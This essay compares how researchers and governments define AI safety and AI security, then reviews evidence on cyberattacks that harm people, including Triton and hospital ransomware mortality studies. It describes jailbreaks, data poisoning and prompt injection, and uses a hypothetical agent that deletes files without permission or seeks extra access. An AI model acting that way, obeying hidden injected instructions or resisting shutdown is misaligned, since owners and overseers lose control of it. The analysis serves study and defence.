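Engineers wrote the program in the reactor's controller line by line and can explain what each line does. Developers of a language model, a kind of AI system that produces text, instead write a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output resembles the text it trains on. They then adjust the weights further so that the model follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Researchers who study how such models go wrong have borrowed the words "safety" and "security" from the older fields, but often use them to mean something different.

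### How "AI safety" grew

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) traces the term "AI safety" to worries about artificial general intelligence that became prominent in the mid-2000s. Artificial general intelligence is a hypothetical system that matches people at most kinds of thinking. The main problem was alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Attackers were a minor concern because the danger was thought to come from the system itself.

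*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) dealt with accidents in ordinary machine learning, such as a cleaning robot switching off its camera so that it no longer sees any mess. It treated security as a separate but closely related field. Qi and colleagues note that Hendrycks and others brought many security problems into AI safety in 2021. Governments then broadened the field further. A discussion paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023 covered societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 included cyberattacks and disinformation. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a discipline that ranges from speculative theory about aligning advanced systems to technical work on inputs deliberately altered to make a model err.

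*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) explains this growth with an idea from psychology. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a child against a weaker one. The word later spread sideways to new settings, such as offices and the internet, and downwards to milder acts, including unintended ones. Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has widened in the same two directions. It has spread sideways from harm to health, property and the environment, and now also covers systemic injustice and human extinction. It has spread downwards from severe trauma to anxiety and low mood.

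Their account describes the word "safety" better than it describes the field of AI safety. If Lin and colleagues have the history right, catastrophe was among the first concerns of the people who called their work AI safety, and biased software came later. Safety engineers see a familiar word extended to cover catastrophe, but alignment researchers may think that their field started with catastrophe and was extended to cover problems like offensive chatbot replies.

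### What "AI security" protects

"AI security" has stayed closer to IT security, the field it grew out of. Lin and colleagues define it as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, with the usual aims of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The main difference is in the list of things to protect. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), a paper by staff of the software company Red Hat, points out that a finished language model is mostly data with some code. Its weights are billions of numbers stored in a file, and a thief who copies that file has most of what the developer paid to create.

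Qi and colleagues list other targets. An attacker may be able to work out from a model's predictions whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or get the model to repeat long passages of that data. Developers also want to keep the system prompt (the standing instructions they give a chatbot) secret, and users want their conversations to stay private. Attacks on integrity include poisoning, in which someone slips false examples into the training data, and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its training or rules forbid.

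A 2026 Royal Society post by the mathematician Desmond Higham gives a small example of an attack on integrity. A person still reads his altered scan of handwriting as "a robot may not injure a human being", but an AI system reads it as "may now injure". Higham defines security as withstanding "malicious or inadvertent" disturbances and safety as meeting functional requirements. By that definition, a coffee stain that made the system misread the text would be a security problem. Lin and colleagues would call it a safety problem because nobody intended it. Khlaaf would deny that meeting requirements amounts to safety.

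### Dividing by intent

Lin and colleagues define AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data and conditions of use. Whether a problem belongs to safety or security therefore depends on whether somebody intended the harm. A self-driving car may be safe in normal traffic but easy to hack, and a medical system may keep its records secret but give biased diagnoses. Lin and colleagues want funders and regulators to use this distinction to choose tools, such as testing under unusual conditions for safety, and encryption and access controls for security.

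The division works well for bugs and break-ins but less well for plain misuse. Suppose a fraudster asks an unrestricted model to write a convincing fake letter from a bank. The fraudster attacks no system, and the model works as its developer built it, so the case doesn't fit the definition of security. It hardly fits "unintended" harm either. Lin and colleagues put deliberate misuse for disinformation under security, which suggests that the user's intent matters more to their classification than their definitions imply.

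Intent can also be hard to determine. Qi and colleagues mention people who feed a chatbot provocative inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's Tay in 2016. Someone doing this for fun and a propagandist could type the same sentence and get the same offensive reply, so it would be odd to assign the two events to different teams.

### Four comparisons instead of a definition

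Qi and colleagues compare safety and security without trying to settle the definitions. They look at what each protects, whether it assumes an attacker, how it frames the problem, and how governments and courts treat it. Like Bloomfield and Rushby, they use the direction of harm to distinguish what each protects.

Qi and colleagues argue that guardrails, meaning a model's learned refusals and the filters that developers put around it, reduce accidental harm even though they fail against attackers. They respond to a common argument that guardrails are useless because jailbreaks get past them easily, and say assessors should judge protection against accidents separately from protection against attackers. They cite image-recognition research in which a defence that attackers could bypass still helped a model cope with ordinary corruption of the images.

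The difference between average and worst-case loss also appears in model training. Developers train a model to refuse a large set of forbidden requests, which lowers the average rate of bad answers to similar requests. A security researcher looks for one forbidden request that the model still answers, and finding one usually discredits the defence.

Qi and colleagues say, with caveats, that an American company that released a model with no guardrails could be liable for the harm that followed. If the company had followed best practice and a user had broken through its guardrails, a court might find that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm. There is also no settled practice for defending language models against attack, so it is harder to show that a company fell short.

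They also found the word "safety" 299 times in a technical report on one of Meta's language models and "security" only five times, never in reference to attacks on AI. That is weak evidence of neglect, because a company may discuss jailbreaks under the heading of safety. But it shows why they want both words spelled out in regulations. An official who reads "AI safety" in the older sense may not realise that the drafters meant it to cover attacks.

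### Alignment as a requirement

Khlaaf's objection is more fundamental. She thinks much of what AI developers call safety isn't safety. Engineers distinguish a system requirement, which states what the system should do, from a safety requirement, which limits the harm it may cause while doing it. In her example, the system requirement is that a self-driving car must get into the correct lane before a turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another driver, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared.

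Khlaaf classes alignment as a system requirement because people's values and intentions are a kind of stakeholder need. A developer who confuses alignment with safety can call a model safe because it does what the developer intended, without asking whether the intention is harmful. For example, a companion chatbot could keep people talking for as long as possible, as its developer intended, and thereby isolate a lonely teenager.

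But she goes too far in saying that alignment shouldn't count even as part of safety. When a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, it meets a requirement and also reduces a hazard. For people who worry about an AI system that resists being shut down, the system's departure from its intended goals is the hazard. She does show that even a well-aligned model needs a hazard analysis.

Khlaaf makes a similar complaint about "red teaming". In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for probing a model until it produces something harmful and then updating the model. Khlaaf thinks this explores what harm the model might do rather than how ready it is to resist an attacker, and that "boundary testing" or "stress testing" would be a better name. One of her examples is *Red Teaming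 Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a 2022 paper by Ganguli and others, which Lin and colleagues cite as an example of AI security. A company that reports having "red-teamed" its model could therefore mean either kind of test, and a customer with a security background will probably assume it means the realistic attack, which is more demanding.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the three accounts to four cases. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own. The entries for the agent, and some of the other entries, are inferences from the definitions.

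| Case | Lin and colleagues | Qi and colleagues | Khlaaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot to get instructions for a weapon | Security, because the user deliberately gets past the filters | A security failure of the guardrail, and a safety harm if someone uses the instructions | A threat that the safety assessment should include as one cause of a hazard |
| An attacker poisons a dataset, and a medical model learns to give wrong diagnoses | Security, because the attacker meant it | A breach of integrity that leads to a safety harm when a patient gets the wrong treatment | A threat to the data that creates a hazard for patients |
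| A model misses skin cancers on darker skin because its training data had too few examples | Safety, because nobody meant it | Safety, with no attacker involved | A safety hazard, even if the model meets its specification |
| An agent deletes files that it had no permission to touch | Safety if it misread its task, security if an attacker steered it | Safety if its operators gave it more freedom than they could control, security if an attacker steered it | A hazard whatever the cause, with any attack as one trigger |

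The accounts agree on how to classify the biased diagnosis, and they differ mainly in emphasis when classifying the poisoned data. The agent that deleted the files is the hardest case because its owner may not know the next morning whether it misunderstood the task or followed an instruction that someone hid in a web page. Either way, the owner would first cut off the agent's access and restore the files. Under Lin and colleagues' definition, the owner would have to find the cause before deciding which team should handle the incident.

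An agent might also seek extra access to help it finish its task, with no human attacker involved. Lin and colleagues classify misaligned goals as a safety problem, and the adversaries they list are all people or organisations. But the security team would still see an account using files it had no right to use, and the tools for preventing that, such as narrow permissions and good logs, come from security.

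### A broken guardrail and a harmless answer

People disagree about whether a jailbreak matters when it doesn't lead to a weapon. Qi and colleagues report that some critics see no reason to worry, because jailbroken models gave naive and impractical answers to the standard test question of how to build a bomb. Qi and colleagues respond that a guardrail is itself a critical property of the system, so breaking it is a security failure whatever the model then produces. Studying guardrails separately from the harm also prepares researchers for more capable models, whose answers may be dangerous.

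Neither Bloomfield and Rushby nor Khlaaf address this argument directly, but their work can be used to answer it. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that safety makes sense only for a system in a particular environment, because the hazards are in the environment. Khlaaf wants assessments to centre on harm to others. A list of successful jailbreaks doesn't show who could get hurt or how badly. A team that concentrates on determined attackers might also neglect cheap measures against common accidents, as Qi and colleagues themselves acknowledge.

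The case for counting the broken guardrail as a failure is stronger, and it doesn't depend on thinking like a security engineer. If the reactor's relief valve stuck during a test, the safety engineer would record a failure even though nothing burst. The reply is more persuasive about priorities, since a company can't fix every flaw at once and should start with the ones that could hurt people. But models have become far more capable since 2024, so the useless answer in the critics' example is poor evidence of what a current model would produce.

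### What a learned model takes away

Bloomfield and Rushby divide safety engineering into eight steps. The first five begin with describing the environment, include hazard analysis, and end with checking that the safety requirements address the hazards. Engineers then specify how the system will work, verify the finished product, and present an assurance case, which is a structured argument that the whole system is safe enough.

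Machine learning makes it harder to specify what a system must do and to verify that it does it. An engineer can specify that a valve must open within two seconds at a given pressure, and then test it. Nobody can write an equally complete rule for recognising a pedestrian, so developers train a model on examples instead. As Khlaaf puts it, a model's design determines how it learns, but not what it will learn. Many of the usual ways to gain confidence in software, such as mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, don't carry over to such a model.

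Foundation models also disrupt the earlier steps, because developers build them for many uses at once. A developer doesn't know whether a customer will put the model in a homework app or a hospital, so it has no fixed operating conditions from which to derive hazards. Anyone can use a chatbot, including people without the kind of training that operators of many critical systems have.

The missing failure rate is a subtler problem, because developers can measure how often a model fails a test. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident its chance of failure is below about 3/*n*. About 300 such trials would support a PFD of 0.01, the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. For extreme risks, Bloomfield and Rushby mention rates of one failure per billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, without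 a failure.

A company can easily run a million trials on a chatbot, but the calculation holds only if the trials resemble future use. Nobody knows what future users will ask, and attackers will look for inputs the tests left out. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that random testing and red teaming give "very low confidence".

Language models lack the firm boundary between instructions and data that security engineers can build into conventional software. A programmer can send a command to a database through one channel and a customer's name through another, so that the database never runs the name as a command, whatever characters it contains. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page it reads as a single sequence of text. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give some parts priority, but the model only tends to respect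 the marks. Prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI model reads, exploits this weakness. Lin and colleagues recommend rigorously cleaning inputs. That works against attacks that depend on particular characters, but almost any ordinary sentence could be an instruction to a language model.

### The critique of frontier AI assurance

Bloomfield and Rushby examined what companies and governments had promised about frontier AI (the most advanced general models) around the time of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. None of the frameworks they examined mentioned hazard analysis, safety requirements or designs in which one component makes up for another's weakness. They relied on weak evidence, such as red teaming, and on adjusting the model when something went wrong, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding the henhouse.

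They also think that the Seoul commitments focus too narrowly on malicious users of future systems. Even without an attacker, AI that is only fairly good could put people out of work, make others worse at their jobs and fill the world with mediocre information. They see more promise in a research proposal called "guaranteed safe" AI, which combines a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier. But by their count it covers only three of the eight steps and omits hazard analysis.

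Their own advice is to put a guard around the model where checking a result is easier than producing it. The guard is a separate component that checks what the model does and is simple enough for engineers to verify. If an AI controller set the reactor's feed valve, the safety instrumented system would be such a guard. A guard that recognises bad medical advice would be much harder to build, because checking the advice takes nearly as much knowledge as giving it. Guards are therefore likely to help most with machines, where the dangerous states are few and measurable, and least with general chatbots.

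### Operational design domains

Khlaaf proposes specifying the missing operating conditions by borrowing the operational design domain from self-driving cars, where it sets out the conditions in which a car should work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city roads or in a storm. Aviation regulators likewise have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf thinks it is equally unproductive to begin by trying to assess a general AI model for every conceivable task.

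Her scheme describes an AI system's domain under five headings:

- the application, such as health or finance
- the people involved, including those whose data the model uses
- the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as training data or a sensor
- protected characteristics, such as race or disability
- the assets at stake

Assessors choose one application and work through combinations of the other categories, looking for hazards. They rate each hazard by severity and frequency, propose measures against it and rate it again, repeating this until no unacceptable risk remains. The measures become safety requirements.

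The skin-cancer model in the table is one of Khlaaf's worked examples. The assessors would enter health as the application, patients as the users, training data as the source and race as the characteristic. Khlaaf rates the hazard as critical and probable. A general accuracy test could easily miss the hazard, since a model that does well on most patients can have a high average score.

The scheme helps assessors find hazards, but not estimate how often they will occur. Khlaaf leaves that question to future research, so the ratings depend on judgment. Enforcing the domain is also difficult. A self-driving car can detect heavy rain and stop, whereas a chatbot that its developer intends for writing letters will often answer a question about chest pain. The domain limits what the system does only if the system can recognise that it has left the domain, and then refuse or hand over to a person.

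### Distress and injustice

AI systems can also cause harm that is neither a physical injury nor a loss of data. A chatbot may drive a user to despair, or a hiring system may turn away qualified applicants because of their race. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding psychological harm to the scope of AI safety but leaving out systemic harm, meaning broad damage to communities and institutions, such as discrimination or the erosion of democracy.

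Their evidence for psychological harm includes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which popular chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23% of prompts. They also discuss a 2024 lawsuit in which a mother alleged that a Character.ai chatbot contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company denied the allegations. A less obvious case is Dora, an automated system that talks to patients of Britain's National Health Service by phone. If Dora handles all the easy cases, doctors may see only the difficult ones and burn out sooner, and exhausted doctors make more mistakes.

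Social media provides a precedent for counting psychological harm. After evidence that the platforms could harm mental health, Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defined harm as "physical or psychological". Fearnley and colleagues also note that safety engineers once took little interest in environmental damage, then learned to assess it with help from outside specialists. They think psychologists could similarly help them assess psychological harm.

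Fearnley and colleagues exclude systemic harm for two reasons. First, the usual methods of risk assessment don't suit harms such as damage to democracy, which develops over years, depends on politics and culture as well as on any AI system, and can't be found by testing a model's outputs. Second, they worry that "safety" would come to mean everything good. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the 2023 summit had stretched the word to "pretty much all values under the sun". They would leave these wider harms to AI ethics, which in their view includes safety as one part.

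The boundary is less firm than it looks because they define psychological harm broadly, as emotional or mental suffering or distress. They say its likely victims include people whom faulty AI systems have falsely accused of debt or caused to be wrongly arrested. If a biased system causes the arrest, the safety assessment includes discrimination through the distress it causes that person. The exclusion mainly removes harms without identifiable individual victims, such as a gradual loss of trust in elections.

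Counting mild distress as harm also makes the total harm harder to assess. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million daily users and upsets one in a thousand of them. That is 100,000 harms a day, nearly all trivial. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how to compare many small harms like these with pollution and injuries from an AI-controlled chemical plant, and they call the answer a value judgment. Fearnley and colleagues reply in part that a system can cause some distress and still be acceptably safe, but someone has to decide how much distress is acceptable.

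Others want a wider scope. Lin and colleagues include systemic harm in AI safety. Habli, who also worked on *Risk of What?*, defines AI safety in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* as "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", and mentions social harm as well as physical and psychological harm. An engineer who has to sign an assessment of one product can reasonably leave out systemic harm, but this is harder to justify for a government, which can study effects across a whole society and may have nobody else to leave that work to.

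### The renamed institutes

Two governments have since narrowed the scope of their institutes. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it listed psychological effects, manipulation, influence on democracy and systemic discrimination among the properties relevant to safety, as Fearnley and Habli record. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said the institute's work wouldn't change, so the announcement changed its stated priorities more clearly than its daily research.

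People had argued about the American institute's scope from the start. Qi and colleagues describe a panel at which some speakers objected to broad definitions of AI safety and others defended them. When the institute launched in 2023, its tasks included setting standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also told it to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems and to oppose what he considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology.

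Both governments used "security" to mean mainly national security and crime, rather than what engineers mean by it, so a chatbot that helps someone make a weapon falls within their remits even if nobody has attacked the chatbot. Lin, Qi and Khlaaf would all count a medical model that accidentally misses cancers as a safety problem, but neither government lists this among its priorities.

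## How breaking into conventional systems injures people

People broke into conventional computers long before they attacked AI models, so most of the evidence on how attacks hurt people involves ordinary software in factories, power plants and hospitals. Few attacks on industrial machinery are known to have injured anyone, but attacks that only stop hospital computers have probably killed dozens of people.

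### From access to injury

An attacker can injure someone through a machine only if several things happen in order. The attacker must gain access to a computer without permission, then alter what the controls do or what the operators see. The physical process must then enter an unsafe state, such as too much pressure in a vessel, and the protection against that state must fail. Finally, someone must be close enough to get hurt.

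Most attacks stop well before they injure anyone. Some intruders get in and do nothing further. SANS, a company that trains security specialists, reports that the industrial security firm Dragos caught intruders apparently preparing to stop operators from controlling or monitoring a plant, though nothing happened straight away. Some had studied how individual control loops worked. SANS takes this as a sign of intent, but a government might also want such access only as an option for a future war.

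Other attackers damage the controls without making the process dangerous. *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) describes a December 2025 attack on more than 30 small wind and solar sites in Poland and attributes it to Russia. The attackers also reached control equipment at a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. They corrupted or erased the software in many control devices, but power and heat kept flowing. Poland's cyber response team concluded that losing all the wind and solar sites at once wouldn't have affected the national grid.

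Often the attack simply stops the plant, which is usually a safe outcome. Ginter and colleagues list four ways this has happened:

- The attacker disables or misuses the industrial computers themselves.
- The owner shuts the plant down as a precaution.
- The plant depends on an office system that the attacker has disabled.
- The attack has stopped an important supplier or customer.

In earlier years, each of the first three accounted for roughly 30% of cases and the last for 10%. So in about 70% of cases, the plant stopped even though the attacker hadn't disrupted its industrial controls. The team couldn't update these shares for 2025, because 65% of the public reports gave too little detail.

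### Changing the process

Stuxnet is the best-known attack that changed a physical process. It targeted Iranian centrifuges, fast-spinning tubes that enriched uranium gas. The malware reached the controllers that set the centrifuges' speed and made the tubes spin too fast or too slowly at intervals, which strained them until some broke. Meanwhile, it sent the monitoring system readings of normal operation, so the operators had no reason to step in.

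Stuxnet put expensive centrifuges into an unsafe physical state and broke them, but there are no public reports of injuries. A centrifuge spins inside a casing, so when it breaks, it mostly damages itself and nearby centrifuges. The same method could be far more dangerous if it overstrained a vessel full of toxic gas.

Cruder attacks can also change a physical process. In 2025, hacktivists, who attack for political reasons, opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam. According to Ginter and colleagues, the attackers used control equipment that the owner had left exposed to the internet, and the dam operated incorrectly for hours. Whether an attack like this injures anyone depends largely on how much water the dam holds and who is downstream.

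An attacker doesn't have to break into a machine if its operators rely on an outside signal. Ginter and colleagues report that the container ship MSC *Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea because a state had interfered with satellite positioning. In another case, a 15-year-old got into an Italian system that sets routes for ships in the Mediterranean and sent several off course, including oil tankers. These ships had crews on board, but a crew that trusts a false position can still steer its ship aground.

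### Reaching the protective layer

In 2017, attackers targeted the safety instrumented system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They used malware, which investigators called Triton, against the plant's Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric.

The attackers first took over a computer that could communicate with the safety controllers, then tried to add their own code to the controllers. Each controller has a physical key that sets whether anyone can reprogram it, and staff had left several keys in the position that allows this. But a Triconex controller runs the same program on three processors and compares them. When their copies of the program failed a check, the controllers treated this as a fault and went into their safe state. This shut down the plant, which the attackers probably didn't intend.

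The plant had already shut down once in June, which staff blamed on a mechanical problem with the safety system. Investigators found the malware only after a second shutdown in August. The safety design worked both times, in the sense that nobody got hurt. But because staff expected faults rather than attackers, the intruders had about two more months inside the plant.

If the new code had loaded cleanly, the controllers might have seemed to work normally but done nothing in an emergency. That alone wouldn't cause an accident, since a safety controller matters only when something else goes wrong. In the reactor example, though, secretly disabling the safety controller would by itself make bursts 200 times as frequent. An attacker who could also disturb the process wouldn't have to wait for a fault. At a petrochemical plant, the result could have been an explosion or a release of toxic gas.

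There is much stronger evidence that Triton could kill people than that it was meant to, though journalists have called it the first malware designed for that purpose. Someone who only wanted to stop production wouldn't need to tamper with the safety controllers. This suggests that the attackers wanted at least the option of causing a disaster, but they may not have decided to use it. In 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute that it said had built the tools used in the attack.

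### When a hospital's computers stop

An attack can also kill people without interfering with any dangerous machine. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organisation's computers or files and demand money to restore them. If they attack a hospital, staff may lose access to records, scans and test results. Patients may then die from illnesses they already had because the hospital can't treat them properly.

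*Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) is the main study of deaths. It links a database of ransomware attacks on American hospitals from 2016 to 2021 with claims to Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Hospitals turn patients away during an attack and so treat a different mix of people, which would make a simple comparison of death rates before and during the attack misleading. The study therefore focuses on patients who were already in hospital when the attack began.

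They compared these patients with others who had arrived in the previous five weeks and whose stay had ended before the attack. The patients still in the hospital were sicker on average, because a long stay is more likely than a short one to overlap with any given date. To account for this, the researchers made the same comparison for the same dates at hospitals that weren't under attack, and measured how much larger the gap was at the attacked hospitals. This method is called difference-in-differences.

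They did this with two sets of comparison hospitals. The first was similar hospitals in the same state but outside the local area, where displaced patients might have affected the results. The second was hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later. The 95% intervals in the table were calculated from the study's standard errors.

| | Similar hospitals in the same state | Hospitals attacked later |
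|---|---|---|
| Admissions in the analysis | 278,301 | 1,438,350 |
| Average share of patients who died in hospital | 3.74% | 3.64% |
| Extra deaths during an attack, in percentage points | 1.27 | 1.40 |
| 95% interval | 0.4 to 2.1 | 0.5 to 2.3 |
| Extra deaths without the two largest attacks | 1.15 | 1.26 |

The extra deaths amount to a rise of 34% or 38% over the average death rate, but patients in hospital during an attack already had a higher risk than average. At similar hospitals that weren't under attack, patients still in bed on the same date were 2.8 percentage points more likely to die than those whose stay had ended, before any adjustment for illness. The rise over the affected patients' own normal risk was therefore less than a third.

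*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites the resulting estimate of 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years, or about one a month. The low and high figures match the study's two estimates if roughly 5,400 patients were in hospital when an attack began. The range therefore seems to reflect the choice of comparison hospitals, not the full statistical uncertainty. Applying the intervals in the table to 5,400 patients gives about 20 to 120 deaths. Deaths among younger patients would add to the total.

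There are good reasons to think the attacks caused these deaths. Nothing that Neprash and colleagues measured predicted the week in which an attack came, so it was more or less chance which patients were affected. This holds even though attacked hospitals tended to be larger and had slightly higher death rates in 2019, at 3.1% against 2.7% for the similar hospitals. An earlier version, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, also titled *Hacked to Pieces*, found a larger rise in deaths in the 31 attacks that news reports linked to diverted ambulances or delayed care. There would be no obvious reason for this if the attacks were harmless.

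The size of the effect is less certain. In the earlier version, the rise was only 0.77 points when compared with other hospitals in the same state, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. One of the published estimates also misses that threshold when the two largest attacks are left out.

McGlave and colleagues also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. This may be because some patients who died in hospital during an attack would otherwise have died soon afterwards at home or in a hospice, in which case the attacks were less deadly than the main estimate suggests. The study can't rule this out. Or the extra deaths may have been too few to stand out among all the deaths over a longer period.

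The main estimate also leaves out everyone who fell ill during the attack. In the first week, attacked hospitals received about 26% fewer emergency patients by ambulance, and most of the patients they didn't receive presumably went elsewhere. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) studied 19,857 visits to two emergency departments near a hospital group that was under attack for a month. More ambulances arrived, waits grew longer and more people left without seeing a doctor.

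Straw and colleagues describe research by Pham and others into people whose hearts stopped outside hospital. At hospitals near one hit by a cyberattack, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. That is a huge drop, but it may rest on very few patients, since one survivor among 22 would give 4.5%. Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals, but they studied patients already admitted there, who were less likely to be harmed by a slow ambulance or a crowded emergency department.

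### WannaCry and the British evidence

The WannaCry ransomware spread around the world in May 2017 and infected 34 of the trusts that run hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS). *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared the week of the attack with other days that spring, and infected trusts with the rest. Admissions at infected trusts fell by about 6%, and the trusts cancelled some 13,500 outpatient appointments, but deaths in emergency departments didn't change.

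That result is weak evidence of safety. The study counted only deaths in the emergency department, so it missed deaths on the wards, where the American researchers found a rise. It also counted few deaths, about 0.3 per trust per day. The 95% interval for the difference between infected and other trusts ran from 0.1 fewer deaths to 0.1 more, which is consistent with a rise of about a third. A researcher also found a way to stop WannaCry spreading on the day it appeared, so the disruption was shorter than it might have been. Ghafur and colleagues call mortality a crude measure of harm.

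By contrast, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* associates the effects of WannaCry with a higher hospital mortality index in 2017. But the index covers the whole year, and about a week of disruption would be unlikely to change it much. The affected hospitals may well have had other problems, such as old equipment, that made both malware infections and patient deaths more likely.

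A breach may do harm even if it doesn't stop any systems from working. Krebs on Security (2019) describes a Vanderbilt University study of more than 3,000 American hospitals, about a tenth of which had suffered a data breach. After a breach, patients with suspected heart attacks waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for an electrocardiogram, and there were as many as 36 extra deaths a year per 10,000 heart attacks. The researchers suspected that the measures hospitals took in response to breaches were the cause. McGlave and colleagues note that breach records of this kind also include misplaced laptops and staff who looked at files without permission, so the figures don't measure the effects of hacking alone.

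### Deaths linked to individual attacks

It is hard to tell which patients would have lived without an attack, so deaths caused by attacks are easier to detect in averages than in individual records. The clearest official link comes from London, where criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for NHS hospitals, in June 2024. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reports that King's College Hospital's trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. The trust listed "a long wait for a blood test result" among several contributing factors, so the attack contributed to the death but was not necessarily the main cause.

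The evidence is weaker in other cases. NPR (2023) reports that an Alabama family sued a hospital after their baby died during a ransomware attack in 2019. The case ended in a settlement, which doesn't establish what caused the death. News outlets also linked a woman's death in Germany to an attack that delayed her emergency care.

Data theft can also contribute to a death. Straw and colleagues describe how a hacker obtained patients' therapy notes from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, and blackmailed the patients, which contributed to one patient's suicide. The attacker harmed the patient through the contents of the notes, without causing a machine to malfunction or treatment to stop.

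Straw and colleagues collected 316 harms, 132 from published studies and 184 from Reddit posts. Staff described broken door systems that kept them from reaching patients in an emergency, and a fetal monitor that was tracking the mother's heartbeat instead of the baby's. The collection is useful to a hospital planning for an attack because it includes failures its planners might not think of. It can't show how often these failures happen, since people post about memorable events and nobody verified the anonymous accounts.

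### Counting industrial attacks

For industry, the most useful count comes from Ginter and colleagues at Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells protection for industrial networks, and ICS STRIVE, which keeps a public record of incidents. They count deliberate, publicly disclosed attacks that they're confident had physical consequences, from production delays to deaths. They found 57 such attacks in 2025 and 76 in 2024, and consider both figures underestimates because companies keep many incidents private.

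The authors have a commercial interest in reporting many incidents, but they publish the full list and opened with the news that the total had fallen by 25%. Peterson (2026), in *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, praises them for both but warns against reading much into percentages when the numbers are this small. If the underlying rate of attacks had stayed the same, chance would still produce a change of this size about one year in ten.

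Peterson attributes 23 of the 57 attacks to ransomware, 11 to hacktivists and 3 to states, leaving 20 from unknown or other sources. Ginter and colleagues think most of the unknown ones were ransomware too, since hacktivists usually boast about their attacks and states seldom carry out such attacks. If so, most of the attackers wanted money, and injuring workers wouldn't help them get it.

The incidents the team treats as most noteworthy mainly involve lost money and delays, and the team mentions no injuries from them. An attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover closed its British factories for over a month and cost the economy an estimated $2.5 billion. Another attack disabled check-in software from Collins Aerospace and disrupted flights for up to 16 days at some airports.

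The list also includes a US military cyberattack that kept Iran from launching missiles at bombers on their way to its nuclear sites. Any deaths in that raid would probably be attributed to the bombs rather than the cyberattack.

Ginter and colleagues leave hospitals off the list because hospitals don't run or defend their computers the way industrial companies do. That is reasonable for a report aimed at factory owners, but the best-known count of attacks with physical consequences therefore omits the attacks with the strongest evidence of deaths.

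### Why industrial attacks have injured so few people

Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, notes in *The Digital Security Equilibrium* (Blavatnik School of Government) that official statistics in most developed countries tend not to attribute any deaths to cyberattacks. He thinks this is partly because people have seldom left human safety entirely to computers. When Britain's air traffic control system failed by accident in August 2023, airlines cancelled flights across the country, but aircraft already in the air landed safely using backup communications and manual flying. If railway signals fail, trains should stop rather than collide. Martin makes an exception for healthcare.

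The Collins Aerospace attack fits his explanation well, since it stranded passengers without making any aircraft less safe to fly. Triton fits less well, because a computer rather than a pilot or operator saved the Saudi plant, by detecting a problem in its own program and stopping the process. Railway signals that halt trains automatically don't depend on human judgment either. Both the plant and the trains had a safe state to fall back on, which mattered more than whether a person or a computer put them in it.

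Healthcare is a bigger problem for this explanation, because some patients still die when hospitals are attacked, even though hospitals haven't left safety entirely to computers. Doctors and nurses keep looking after patients during an attack, usually with pen and paper, but treatment for sepsis can't stop for a week the way a refinery can. A better explanation for why attacks have injured few people in industry is probably that most industrial processes can stop without hurting anyone. Aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so they need pilots who can fly without help from the ground.

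Manual alternatives can also disappear as organizations automate. When attackers twice disabled Russia's system for tracking animal products in 2025, some meat plants switched to printed certificates, while others had automated so much that they had to stop. A hospital that can no longer work on paper would be in a much worse position, because patients' lives depend on it.

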